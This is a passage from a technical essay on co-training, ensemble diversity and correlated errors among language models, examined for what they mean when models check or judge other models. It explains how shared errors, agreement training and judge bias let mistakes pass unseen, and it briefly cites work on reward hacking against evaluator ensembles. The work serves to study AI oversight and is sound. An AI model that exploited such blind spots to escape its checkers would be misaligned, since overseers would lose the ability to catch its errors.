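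The bound from Dasgupta and colleagues excludes constant answers by requiring a positive gᵢ for every class. If the page classifier never answers "course page", it disagrees with the link classifier on every page that the link classifier puts in that class, so m is 100% there and g is at most −1. If neither classifier ever gives that answer, there are no examples from which to compute g. Without a requirement like this, an agreement objective gives constant answers a perfect score. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) contrasts co-training with co-regularisation, a related method in which the developer minimises disagreement on unlabelled data and errors on labelled data together. Constant answers then score worse because of their errors on the labelled data.

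Co-training with identical views fails for another reason. Two copies of the same learning algorithm, given the same view and the same 12 labelled pages, produce the same classifier, so neither gives the other any new information. Their agreement rate is also worthless as evidence, because any rule agrees perfectly with its own copy, even a rule irrelevant to the class. Someone who applied the bound despite its independence assumption could calculate an error rate near zero for such a rule.

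The most troublesome case for oversight is a misleading cue that appears in both views. In a bilingual department where French pages have French links and English pages have English links, a rule that sorts by language always agrees across the two views. Blum and Mitchell represent the problem as a graph, with a point for every page text on the left, a point for every link text on the right, and a line between any two that occur together. Two rules that always agree correspond to a division of the points that no line crosses. No line crosses the division by language, just as none crosses the division by class. The labelled pages help only if they contradict the cue. If the three labelled course pages are in English and the nine others are in French, the labels fit the language rule as well as they fit the class rule.

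A cue can also do damage when it affects only some of the pages. Suppose the link classifier is again right on 70% of pages, but now it is wrong on exactly the French ones rather than at random. A perfect page classifier would agree with it on 70% of pages, while one that makes the same mistakes would agree with it on all of them, so training for agreement favours the one with the errors. Two language models that learned the same misconception from the same web text are in a similar position.

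### A weaker condition on the data and a stronger one on the learners

Real views are rarely independent, so Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, looked for a condition that more datasets could meet. They assume classifiers that either label an example positive with confidence or give no opinion. Their condition, *expansion*, requires a constant ε greater than zero such that, for positive examples and for every pair of sets on which the two classifiers might be confident,

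P(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε × min[P(both are confident), P(neither is confident)].

If both classifiers are confident on 30% of the positive examples, exactly one on 20% and neither on 50%, the condition holds at that point for any ε up to 0.67. The confident classifier can teach the other on that 20%. If that share were zero, training would be stuck, however many examples remained unlabelled.

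In one illustration, the examples fall into clusters in each view. If the views were independent, a page from a given course-page cluster would be equally likely to have links from any of the course-link clusters. Expansion allows each page cluster to connect to only three link clusters, provided that the network as a whole is well connected. A label given to one page spreads to its cluster, then to the three connected link clusters, and so on over many rounds. With independent views, one round would be enough in principle, so expansion also explains why the algorithm used in practice runs for many rounds.

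Expansion can hold even when the two views are nearly identical. In another example, each view is a list of numbers, the positive examples fill a rectangular region, and the second view is a copy of the first with one randomly chosen number redrawn. Expansion still holds, with an ε that shrinks as the lists get longer.

In exchange, Balcan and colleagues need learners that are never "confident but wrong". Such learners exist for some problems. For example, if the positive examples fill a rectangle, a learner can draw the smallest rectangle around the positives it knows, and everything inside it will be positive. This assumption replaces the protection that independence gave, since copying a confident label does no harm if confident labels are always correct. But an overseer can't assume that confident errors never happen.

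Balcan and colleagues also estimated what happens when the assumption fails slightly because a small fraction of examples look positive in one view and negative in the other. At first, correctly labelled positives multiply quickly while the share of wrong labels grows slowly. Once most positives are labelled, the wrong labels keep multiplying and catch up. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, overall accuracy rises to a peak and then declines. Simulations with noise rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1% followed the predicted pattern. If the process continues, their equations predict that the two classifiers will agree completely because both will label every example positive.

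### Co-training uses up the disagreement it needs

Wang and Zhou dropped the special assumptions about views and asked when two classifiers that label random examples for each other are guaranteed to improve. Each classifier can learn from the other only where they disagree, but some of the labels it receives are wrong, at a rate limited by the other's error rate. Improvement therefore requires disagreement to exceed error by some margin. If the initial error rates are e₁ and e₂, the guarantee for both classifiers requires an initial disagreement above the larger of e₁ + e₂/2 and e₂ + e₁/2.

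For two classifiers that each err on 10% of examples, this threshold is 15%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of examples, which is enough. Their disagreement can range from zero, when they make identical errors, to 20%, when they never err on the same example. A pair below the threshold may still improve, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Wang and Zhou also prove that retraining a classifier on its partner's labels does not, on average, increase the disagreement between the two. Useful disagreement therefore tends to shrink as training proceeds. In the 10% example with independent views, a page classifier with error rate e disagrees with the original link classifier on 0.1 + 0.8e of the examples. This stays above the required 0.15 only while e is above 6.25%, and the guarantee no longer applies below that.

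After enough rounds, the error rates and the disagreement both level off. Wang and Zhou argue that the two classifiers become nearly alike and co-training turns into self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels, including the wrong ones, and may get worse. Blum and Mitchell's theorem guarantees arbitrarily high accuracy only when the views are independent given the class. Disagreement also vanishes when co-training succeeds completely, because two perfect classifiers never differ, so we can't tell from its disappearance alone whether co-training has succeeded or failed.

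The experiments fit this account fairly well. On the course pages, classifiers trained on 12 examples had learned very little, so disagreement rose for a few rounds before declining. Wang and Zhou also trained pairs of different algorithms on the page text alone. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, disagreed more with a simple probabilistic classifier than with a neural network, and it improved more when paired with the probabilistic one. This suggests that the disagreement need not come from separate views. But the two partners differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement.

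### What an ensemble gains from spread

Co-training uses disagreement during learning. An ensemble that averages its members' outputs also benefits from disagreement after training, and when those outputs are numbers, an exact formula gives the size of the benefit. In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) measure disagreement by how much the members' outputs vary, which they call *ambiguity*.

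Let y be the true value for some input, vᵢ the output of member i, and v̄ the weighted average of the outputs, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1. Each member's error splits into two parts:

vᵢ − y = (vᵢ − v̄) + (v̄ − y).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

Σ wᵢ(vᵢ − y)² = Σ wᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)² + (v̄ − y)² + 2(v̄ − y) Σ wᵢ(vᵢ − v̄).

The last sum is zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives

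(v̄ − y)² = Σ wᵢ(vᵢ − y)² − Σ wᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)².

The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their outputs. Suppose the truth is 10 and two equally weighted members output 8 and 13. A developer then trains both to output their average, 10.5.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Members' outputs | 8 and 13 | 10.5 and 10.5 |
| Members' squared errors | 4 and 9 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
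| Average member error | 6.5 | 0.25 |
| Spread | 6.25 | 0 |
| Ensemble error | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each member has become far more accurate, but the ensemble gives the same answer as before. Before training, an overseer who didn't know the truth could see that the members were 5 apart and conclude that their average squared error was at least 6.25, since the ensemble's error cannot be negative. After training, the members agree, so the same reasoning gives a lower limit of zero. Krogh and Vedelsby stress that although large ambiguity guarantees a large average error, small ambiguity does not guarantee a small one.

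Pulling members to their own average always lowers the average member error by exactly the spread, however far that average is from the truth. If the truth were 20 instead of 10, the average member error would fall from 96.5 to 90.25, again by 6.25, and the ensemble error would be 90.25 both before and after. As with the paired checkers earlier, testing each member alone would make the training look successful. Training that also uses correct answers can move the average, so a fair test has to compare the whole ensemble before and after.

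Krogh and Vedelsby concluded that disagreement among an ensemble's networks is desirable as long as their individual errors don't grow. Some increase in those errors may even be worth accepting. In *Learning with ensembles*, Sollich and Krogh solved a simple mathematical model in which large ensembles do best when their members over-fit, meaning that they learn some of the noise in their training data.

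Disagreement can also show where a correct label would be most useful. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to reproduce a square wave, adding one labelled point at a time. When they searched 800 random candidates and chose the point where the networks disagreed most, the ensemble reached significantly lower error than with points picked at random, and results varied less between runs. If they had first trained the networks to agree everywhere, the networks would not have disagreed on any of the candidates, and the choice would have been random.

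### What changes when the outputs are classes

Classifiers usually output probabilities, and developers usually train them with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) carries the idea over by defining diversity as the average member loss minus the ensemble loss. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) notes that, for any strictly convex loss, such as cross-entropy or squared error, this difference is never negative and is zero only when all members make the same prediction. An averaged ensemble is therefore still at least as good as its average member.

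Whether an overseer can compute the difference without labels depends on how the ensemble combines its members. If it averages the raw scores from which the probabilities are computed, the difference equals the average divergence between the ensemble's distribution and each member's, which requires no label. If it averages the probabilities, which Abe and colleagues describe as the most common practice, the difference depends on the true class. Suppose two members give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, so the ensemble gives it 0.7. The difference is 0.04 if the answer is A and 0.29 if it is B. The overseer can still see that the members disagree, but can't convert their disagreement into an amount of error without the label. The Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities, is an exception and keeps the original label-free formula.

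A majority vote can do worse than its average member, because counting right and wrong answers is not a convex loss. The amount of disagreement doesn't show whether this has happened. Suppose ten members split six to four on a yes-or-no question. If the six are right, the average member's error is 40% and the vote's error is zero. If the six are wrong, the average member's error is 60% and the vote's error is 100%.

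If a developer trains all ten members to give the majority answer, the average member error falls from 40% to zero in the first case and rises from 60% to 100% in the second, where training removes the only four correct answers. Moving members to the group's answer could never make them worse on average under squared error, but it can under majority voting. The same arithmetic applies when a developer trains a language model on its own majority answer.

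## How far the errors of existing models already overlap

Most of the worked examples so far began with checkers whose errors were independent. Real language models learn from much of the same text and often make the same mistakes before any developer trains them to agree, so an agreement objective has less independence to remove than those examples suggest.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong, for every pair of models on two public leaderboards. On HELM, a collection of tests run by Stanford University, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. The average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if both had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard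 of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The average pair there matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picking.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some are closer to the right answer. Two models may therefore choose the same wrong answer because they share a flaw or because the question would mislead most readers. In both cases, comparing their answers does not reveal the error.

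In the same study, sharing a developer raised the estimated match rate by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while raising both models from average accuracy to one standard deviation above it added about 13.5. Models from different developers can also make nearly identical errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

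Errors overlap on numerical questions too. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. Their errors correlated at 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme items. The correlation was not distinguishably higher between models of the same family than between other models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is loose.

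### Similarity beyond what accuracy explains

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure that subtracts the agreement two models owe to accuracy alone, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. It is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each picks an option at random according to its own stated probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is the same probability for two independent models of the same accuracy. If the models give the correct option average probabilities a₁ and a₂, and every question has k options, then

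c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1).

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same one of the k − 1 wrong options. Two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions have an expected agreement of 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is 0.42. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would. Unlike the error correlation, κ counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

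Goel and colleagues used it to study models that grade other models. Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks are deserved, since accurate models resemble a capable judge and also earn better marks. But with accuracy held fixed, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

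Shared errors can produce such a bias without any favouritism. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the key for grading other models. A wrong answer then earns credit whenever the judge makes the same mistake, which inflates the scores of models weaker than the judge. A model more accurate than the judge loses credit when it correctly answers a question the judge gets wrong.

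Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels supplied by weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The strong models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their weak supervisors' 79.2%. They gained more on tasks where the two models were less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy.

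Goel and colleagues also trained a copy of the student on correct answers to find out what the student had learned. On questions that this copy got wrong and the weak supervisor got right, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which suggests that it had gained knowledge from the supervisor. Some of these correct answers may be due to chance, since two training runs of the same model also differ on borderline questions. Still, the result fits the theory of co-training, in which a classifier can learn from a partner only where the two disagree.

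Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and used the same measure, κ, to compare each model with those from other developers in its band. More accurate models were more similar to each other, even though κ already discounts shared correct answers. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend. If the trend continues, checkers will share more of their mistakes just as those mistakes become harder for people to find.

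### False agreement between pairs of open models

Gorbett and colleagues measured how much false agreement comes from error rates and how much from correlation. They used 15 models with downloadable weights, from five families and ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, which covered simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences from one sentence to another, and the sentiment of film reviews. Each pair of models on one dataset formed a cell, for 498 cells in all.

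Each model's verdict on a claim was measured in two ways, by the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asked whether the claim was true and by a probe on the model's final layer. One kind of probe, called mass-mean, was built from the difference between the average activations on true and on false claims, and another was built by logistic regression.

The outputs were heavily skewed towards "Yes". At the ordinary threshold, two models' outputs accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time. For a fairer comparison, Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each model's output so that the output and the probe on that model accepted the same number of claims.

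| | Two models' outputs | Two mass-mean probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from error rates alone | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part due to correlated errors | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Probes reduced false agreement by 4.2 points, 3.9 of which came from greater accuracy. The probes' errors were no more independent than the outputs'. With logistic probes, false agreement was 8.8%, but the error correlation was 0.12 higher than for the matched outputs. Mass-mean probes reduced false agreement on popular misconceptions from 21.0% to 10.2%, but did slightly worse than the outputs on questions about a passage.

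This comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled claims and the outputs were not. It might also exaggerate the correlation between probes, because both probes in a pair learned from the same examples. When Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes on separate halves of the data, the correlation fell by 0.043 for logistic probes and did not fall for mass-mean probes, while false agreement stayed the same.

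Coverage, the share of the better probe's errors that the weaker probe exposed, averaged only 43% for mass-mean probes and 39% for logistic ones. If the probes' errors were independent, coverage would equal one minus the weaker probe's error rate, or 80% for a probe that wrongly accepts 20% of false claims.

When agreement training leads one checker to copy another, undetected errors rise by a smaller proportion if coverage starts low. In the earlier example, coverage began at 90%, so a checker that learned to copy its partner multiplied the undetected errors by ten. If coverage begins at 40%, 60% of the better checker's errors already go undetected, and copying raises that to 100%, an increase of two-thirds. With perfect reviewers, training would then break even if it also cut the better checker's error rate by 40%, compared with 90% in the earlier example.

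People often look for independence by pairing models from different families. With mass-mean probes, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement barely differed, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation also fell, from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9% against 8.4%). Two of the families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average, which made the cross-family pairs look worse. Without them, false agreement fell by 0.9 points with mass-mean probes and not at all with logistic ones. False agreement in individual cells ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an overseer learns far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

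Comparing probes trained on both statements of each complementary pair with probes trained on only one comes closer to measuring the effect of training for consistency. The size of the difference varied with the dataset and the kind of probe.

| Share of false agreement visible as contradictions | Mass-mean, trained on both | Mass-mean, trained on one | Logistic, trained on both | Logistic, trained on one |
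|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 77% | 81% | 48% | 98% |
| Questions about a passage | 5% | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Inference between sentences | 21% | 46% | 39% | 60% |
| Film reviews | 34% | 32% | 37% | 59% |

The difference arose even though the training used correct labels and never compared one model's probe with another's. But the table gives shares, so it doesn't show whether the total number of shared errors rose or fell.

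### Panels of judges

Adding models to a panel improves its accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and used the majority view of 100 people as the answer key. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority of nine independent judges with the same error patterns would have been right on about 94%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

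All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different model families. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

People disagreed about many of these items, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But this disagreement can't explain most of the overlap, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

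Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all the models in a panel fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. Every model failed on 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times what a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. This estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4. Neither voting among these models nor picking one model per question can solve these problems, because none of the models' answers is correct.

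An error that all judges share also cannot be detected from their scores alone. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for judges that give numerical scores. Suppose every judge overrates a response by three points. The scores are then identical to those for a response that really is three points better, so no calculation on the scores can tell the two cases apart. The overseer needs outside evidence of quality, such as a test the response must pass.

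Shared errors do more harm when a developer uses the panel to choose among many responses, because the winning response is likely to be one that the judges overrate. If the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the panel's error inflates the winning score by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where K is the number of candidates and v bounds the spread of the panel's average error. With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, using five judges reduces v to 60% of its value for one judge, and adding more can never reduce it below 50%.

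Afrin and Shihab also had five judges score 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing the solution with the highest average score gave a correct one for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct solution among the 32. Averaging still beat the typical single judge by 2.8 percentage points, and more complex ways of weighting the judges were not reliably better.

### What could have caused the overlap

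None of these studies isolates an agreement objective as the cause. The models share web text, architectures and fine-tuning methods, and some may have been trained on one another's outputs. Hard questions also produce some of the overlap, but apparently not most of it. Kohli simulated judges that find the same items hard but otherwise err independently, and shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. Mistakes in the answer key could also make accurate models seem to err together. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of their reference labels, the average correlation between ten judges rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. Random flips may not resemble real mistakes, though, which could cluster on ambiguous items.

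Hossain and colleagues also ran a small controlled experiment in which they fine-tuned three open models as judges with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and measured each model with two prompts before and after. The error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, and accuracy rose from 61.3% to 62.0%. So training several models for the same job doesn't necessarily make their errors more alike. However, these models were trained on preferences and were not rewarded for matching another judge.

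Goel and colleagues note that a causal test would need a way to make models less similar without making them less capable. Training models to agree raises a similar problem because it may change their accuracy along with their similarity, so an experiment on it has to report both.

### Whether accuracy matters more than diversity

A developer could accept these findings and still argue that accuracy matters more than independence, and much of the evidence supports this. Probes reduced false agreement because they were more accurate, while choosing models from different families hardly reduced it. The best single judge usually matched or beat Kohli's panel. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which firms used language models to rank applicants. Firms hired the best candidates when each used one of the latest models, even though these models were more correlated, as well as more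 accurate, than a random selection of models.

Hossain and colleagues' study allows a more direct comparison. Five small open models and six frontier models from four providers judged which of two responses was better for each of 400 prompts. The frontier models were far more accurate, but their errors were more correlated. Applying the formula for false agreement to the group averages gives approximate figures for a typical pair.

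| Pair of judges | Error rates | Error correlation | Both wrong | They disagree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two open models | 34% and 34% | 0.20 | 16% | 36% | 53% |
| Two frontier models | 11% and 11% | 0.44 | 5.5% | 11% | 50% |
| One frontier, one open | 11% and 34% | 0.07 | 4.8% | 35% | 57% |

Two frontier models are wrong together only a third as often as two open ones, even though their errors are more correlated, because they are much more accurate. But a frontier model paired with an open one does at least as well as two frontier models. The open model errs three times as often as the frontier model it replaces, but its errors fall on different items. The mixed pair also gives the overseer more to review, because it disagrees on 35% of items instead of 11%. The weaker but more independent partner is therefore a reasonable choice if review is easy and reliable, but not if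 nobody has time to review a third of the cases.

Diversity has a clearer benefit when accuracy is equal. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how much structure 38 models' responses to everyday prompts share by measuring how well they compress together. Pairs of models that shared less structure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen for this diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other groups of similar capability. Chen also found that a diverse ensemble beat a correlated one of the same quality, although combining models rarely beat the best single model.

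Comparing a panel's accuracy with that of its best member also ignores disagreement within the panel, which can warn of errors. On Kohli's main dataset, the majority was right on 90.9% of unanimous items and 63.1% of the rest. By those figures, about 250 of its 280 wrong verdicts came with at least one dissenting vote. The best judge was nearly as accurate as the panel, but using it alone would have given the overseer no such warning. To act on every warning, however, the overseer would have had to review 681 of the 1,000 items.

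## Experiments on ensembles trained together

Experiments on ensembles can isolate the effect of an agreement objective, which comparisons of existing models cannot. A researcher trains the same networks twice, once separately and once with a loss term that rewards matching predictions, and compares the results. Most of the experiments described here date from 2017 to 2021 and used image classifiers that are very small by today's standards, so they are not a guide to current language models.

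### Networks that learn from each other

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Mutual Learning*, trained two networks side by side on the same labelled images. Each network had two goals, to predict the correct label and to match the other network's probabilities. The loss for the first network is

L₁ = C₁ + KL(p₂ ‖ p₁).

C₁ is the cross-entropy loss, computed from the correct labels. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over classes m of p₂(m) log[p₂(m)/p₁(m)]. It is zero when the two networks give every class the same probability, and it grows as p₁ departs from p₂. The second network's loss is the same, with the two networks swapped.

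Every network improved on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. Two copies of ResNet-32, a small image classifier, went from 69.0% accuracy to 71.2% and 70.8%. Two copies of a network about 70 times larger went from 78.7% to 80.3% and 80.1%. Large networks improved even when trained with a much smaller and less accurate partner.

Zhang and colleagues ask why networks that teach each other don't fall into groupthink, where "the blind lead the blind". They answer that the labels keep the networks from drifting together towards a wrong answer. The networks learn to classify every training image correctly, so they soon agree on the top class, but they can still teach each other how likely the other classes are. A network trained with a partner gives plausible alternatives more probability than a network trained alone, which puts almost all of it on one class. When Zhang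 and colleagues added random noise to the trained weights, the training loss rose much less for networks trained together than for those trained alone, which suggests a more robust solution.

This explanation also gives an overseer reason to worry, because networks that have learned the same second choices could well pick the same wrong answer when the first choice fails on a new image. Zhang and colleagues concede that mutual learning makes the networks more alike, but they wanted to produce one good network rather than a diverse group.

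Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Distributed Neural Network Training Through Online Distillation*, used nearly the same loss, under the name *codistillation*, to speed up very large training runs. With n copies of a model, copy i minimises

φ(y, fᵢ) + ψ(average of the other copies' predictions, fᵢ),

where y is the label, fᵢ is the copy's own prediction, φ is the ordinary loss and ψ penalises a mismatch. For an initial period they left ψ out. Early predictions are poor teachers, and the delay keeps the copies different for longer.

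Two codistilled copies of a language model, trained on web text, needed half as many steps to match the lowest error of ordinary training, and their error then fell further. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, codistillation reached 75% accuracy after 5,250 steps instead of 7,250.

In a further test, codistillation was only slightly better than ordinary training when both copies of the language model trained on the same text, but much better when they trained on different text. This fits the theory of co-training, in which a partner helps by providing information the learner lacks. Anil and colleagues suggest that linking every copy to every other might make a large group "too similar, too quickly", and that linking them in a ring might work better.

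They also measured how much a model's predictions change when a developer retrains it from scratch. For a network that predicts whether people will click on an advertisement, the predicted probabilities of two retrained versions differed by 0.029 on average. Codistillation reduced this difference by about a third, to 0.019. The prediction loss fell only slightly, from 0.4480 to 0.4458, though much of that loss would remain even with a perfect model because clicks are partly random. Developers want stable predictions because an update then causes fewer surprises. But an overseer who compares two versions to find doubtful cases would see less disagreement, even though the overall loss is nearly the same.

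### Better members, and sometimes a worse ensemble

Chen, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Online Knowledge Distillation with Diverse Peers*, measured diversity as well as accuracy. They trained groups of four classifiers that shared their early layers and had separate final layers. In the CL-ILR method, all members learn from the plain average of the group's predictions. In the ONE method, they all learn from an average with learned weights. For comparison, they also trained groups with the same structure but no matching term.

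The table gives error rates on CIFAR-100. The last column is the difference between the previous two and shows how much the group gains by averaging its predictions.

| Network and training | Average member | Ensemble | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, no matching | 27.84% | 23.74% | 4.10 |
| ResNet-32, plain average (CL-ILR) | 27.44% | 27.01% | 0.43 |
| ResNet-32, weighted average (ONE) | 26.50% | 24.90% | 1.60 |
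| ResNet-110, no matching | 23.54% | 20.18% | 3.36 |
| ResNet-110, plain average (CL-ILR) | 21.56% | 20.19% | 1.37 |
| ResNet-110, weighted average (ONE) | 21.67% | 20.14% | 1.53 |

Matching made the average member more accurate in every case. But with ResNet-32, it raised the ensemble's error by a relative 14% under CL-ILR and 5% under ONE. With ResNet-110, a deeper network, the members' higher accuracy almost exactly offset the smaller gain from averaging. VGG-16 gained almost nothing from averaging under any method, and its ensembles performed about equally well.

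Chen and colleagues measured diversity directly as the average distance between two members' predicted probabilities. Under both matching methods, this distance rose at the very start of training and then dropped quickly. It rose again, more slowly, after epoch 150, when they lowered the learning rate.

They ran a similar test of deep mutual learning on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, using fully separate networks. In four of five architectures, the mutually trained ensemble had a higher error than an ensemble of networks trained alone. In three of those four, the individual members had improved.

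Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on another task, recognising the same person in photographs from different cameras. Ensembles of networks trained together did better on it than ensembles of networks trained apart. The individual networks had improved a great deal, with the average score of a pair rising from 46.1 to 52.2, which could make up for some loss of diversity. Zhang and colleagues also combined the networks by joining their internal features instead of averaging their predictions.

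Chen and colleagues then proposed a method that keeps the members from becoming too similar. Each member gives its own weights to the others' predictions, so no two members learn from quite the same target. Each can also learn from a strong member without being made worse by a weak one. With ResNet-32, an ensemble of three such members had an error of 23.45%, slightly below the 23.74% of four members trained without matching. *Online Knowledge Distillation via Multi-branch Diversity Enhancement* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2020) added a loss term that pushes the members' final layers apart. This term and a new way of weighting the predictions together cut the ResNet-32 ensemble's error from 23.22% to 22.63%.

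So matching need not ruin an ensemble, although a later retest found weaker results for the repair. *DICE* (Rame and Cord, 2021) compared these methods with training without matching in nine set-ups on CIFAR-100. ONE gave a worse ensemble in all nine, by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, including with ResNet-110, where Chen and colleagues had found a tie. The method with individual weights was worse in five set-ups, by up to 1.5 points, and better in four, by at most 0.2.

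### Training members to differ

If matching can weaken an ensemble, a developer might try the opposite and reward the members for differing. Jeffares and colleagues studied this with a single adjustable setting, β:

loss = average member loss − β × diversity.

Diversity is the average member loss minus the ensemble loss, so β = 0 trains each member on its own loss, and β = 1 trains the members only on the loss of their combined answer. A negative β penalises diversity, so the objective rewards agreement.

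Setting β to 1 works badly, even though it trains the ensemble's answer directly, and that is the answer the developer will use. In eight comparisons on ImageNet, ensembles trained jointly were between 4 and 14 percentage points less accurate than ensembles of members trained independently. Five copies of ResNet-18, for example, reached 68.1% when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly.

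Jeffares and colleagues trace the failure to what they call *learner collusion*. Suppose the true value is 10 and two members both output 10.5. If one member shifts up by 5 and the other down by 5, they output 15.5 and 5.5. The average is still 10.5, so the ensemble's squared error is still 0.25. But the average member error has risen from 0.25 to 25.25, and the diversity has risen from 0 to 25 even though the members have learned nothing different.

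The formula explains when this happens. The shift adds 25 to the average member loss and 25 to diversity, so it changes the training loss by 25(1 − β). The loss rises by 25 when β is 0 and by 2.5 when β is 0.9. At β = 1 the shift leaves the loss unchanged, and above 1 larger shifts lower it without limit. In experiments on four datasets with numerical targets, diversity stayed fairly low for most values of β and rose sharply as β approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's error.

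Two further tests supported the diagnosis. Jeffares and colleagues subtracted each member's constant offset, meaning the average difference between its outputs and the ensemble's. In jointly trained ensembles, this typically removed about half the diversity without changing the ensemble's answers. When they removed some members at random after training, the error of jointly trained ensembles rose sharply because the remaining members no longer balanced each other. The error of ensembles trained with a low β barely changed.

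The spurious diversity persists on test examples, but the low loss that joint training achieved on the training examples does not carry over. An overseer could therefore see much disagreement that means very little. A constant offset makes two members differ by the same amount on easy and hard cases, so it doesn't help the overseer choose which cases to check. An overseer could subtract the offset too, because doing so requires no correct answers. The other half of the disagreement varies from case to case, and some of it may also be collusion.

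### When forced diversity hurts

Abe and colleagues tested both rewarding and penalizing diversity on a larger scale, with 574 ensembles of image classifiers and four measures of diversity. They compared each result with that of an ordinary ensemble, whose members they trained without any reward or penalty for differing. The effects of the rewards and penalties depended on the size of the networks.

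| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity rewarded | 73% of 86 ensembles improved | 61% of 134 got worse, 29% showed no significant change |
| Diversity penalised | 56% of 82 got worse, 40% stayed the same, 4% improved | 74% of 149 stayed about the same or improved |

Abe's *The Best Deep Ensembles Sacrifice Predictive Diversity*, an earlier workshop paper, made the stronger claim that rewarding diversity "almost always yields worse ensembles". The later experiments limit this claim to large networks. In the notation of Jeffares and colleagues, an ImageNet ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks was 71.5% accurate when diversity was neither rewarded nor penalized (β = 0). Its accuracy was 71.1% and 70.2% with rewards for diversity of β = 0.5 and β = 0.9, and 71.4% with a slight penalty (β = −0.1).

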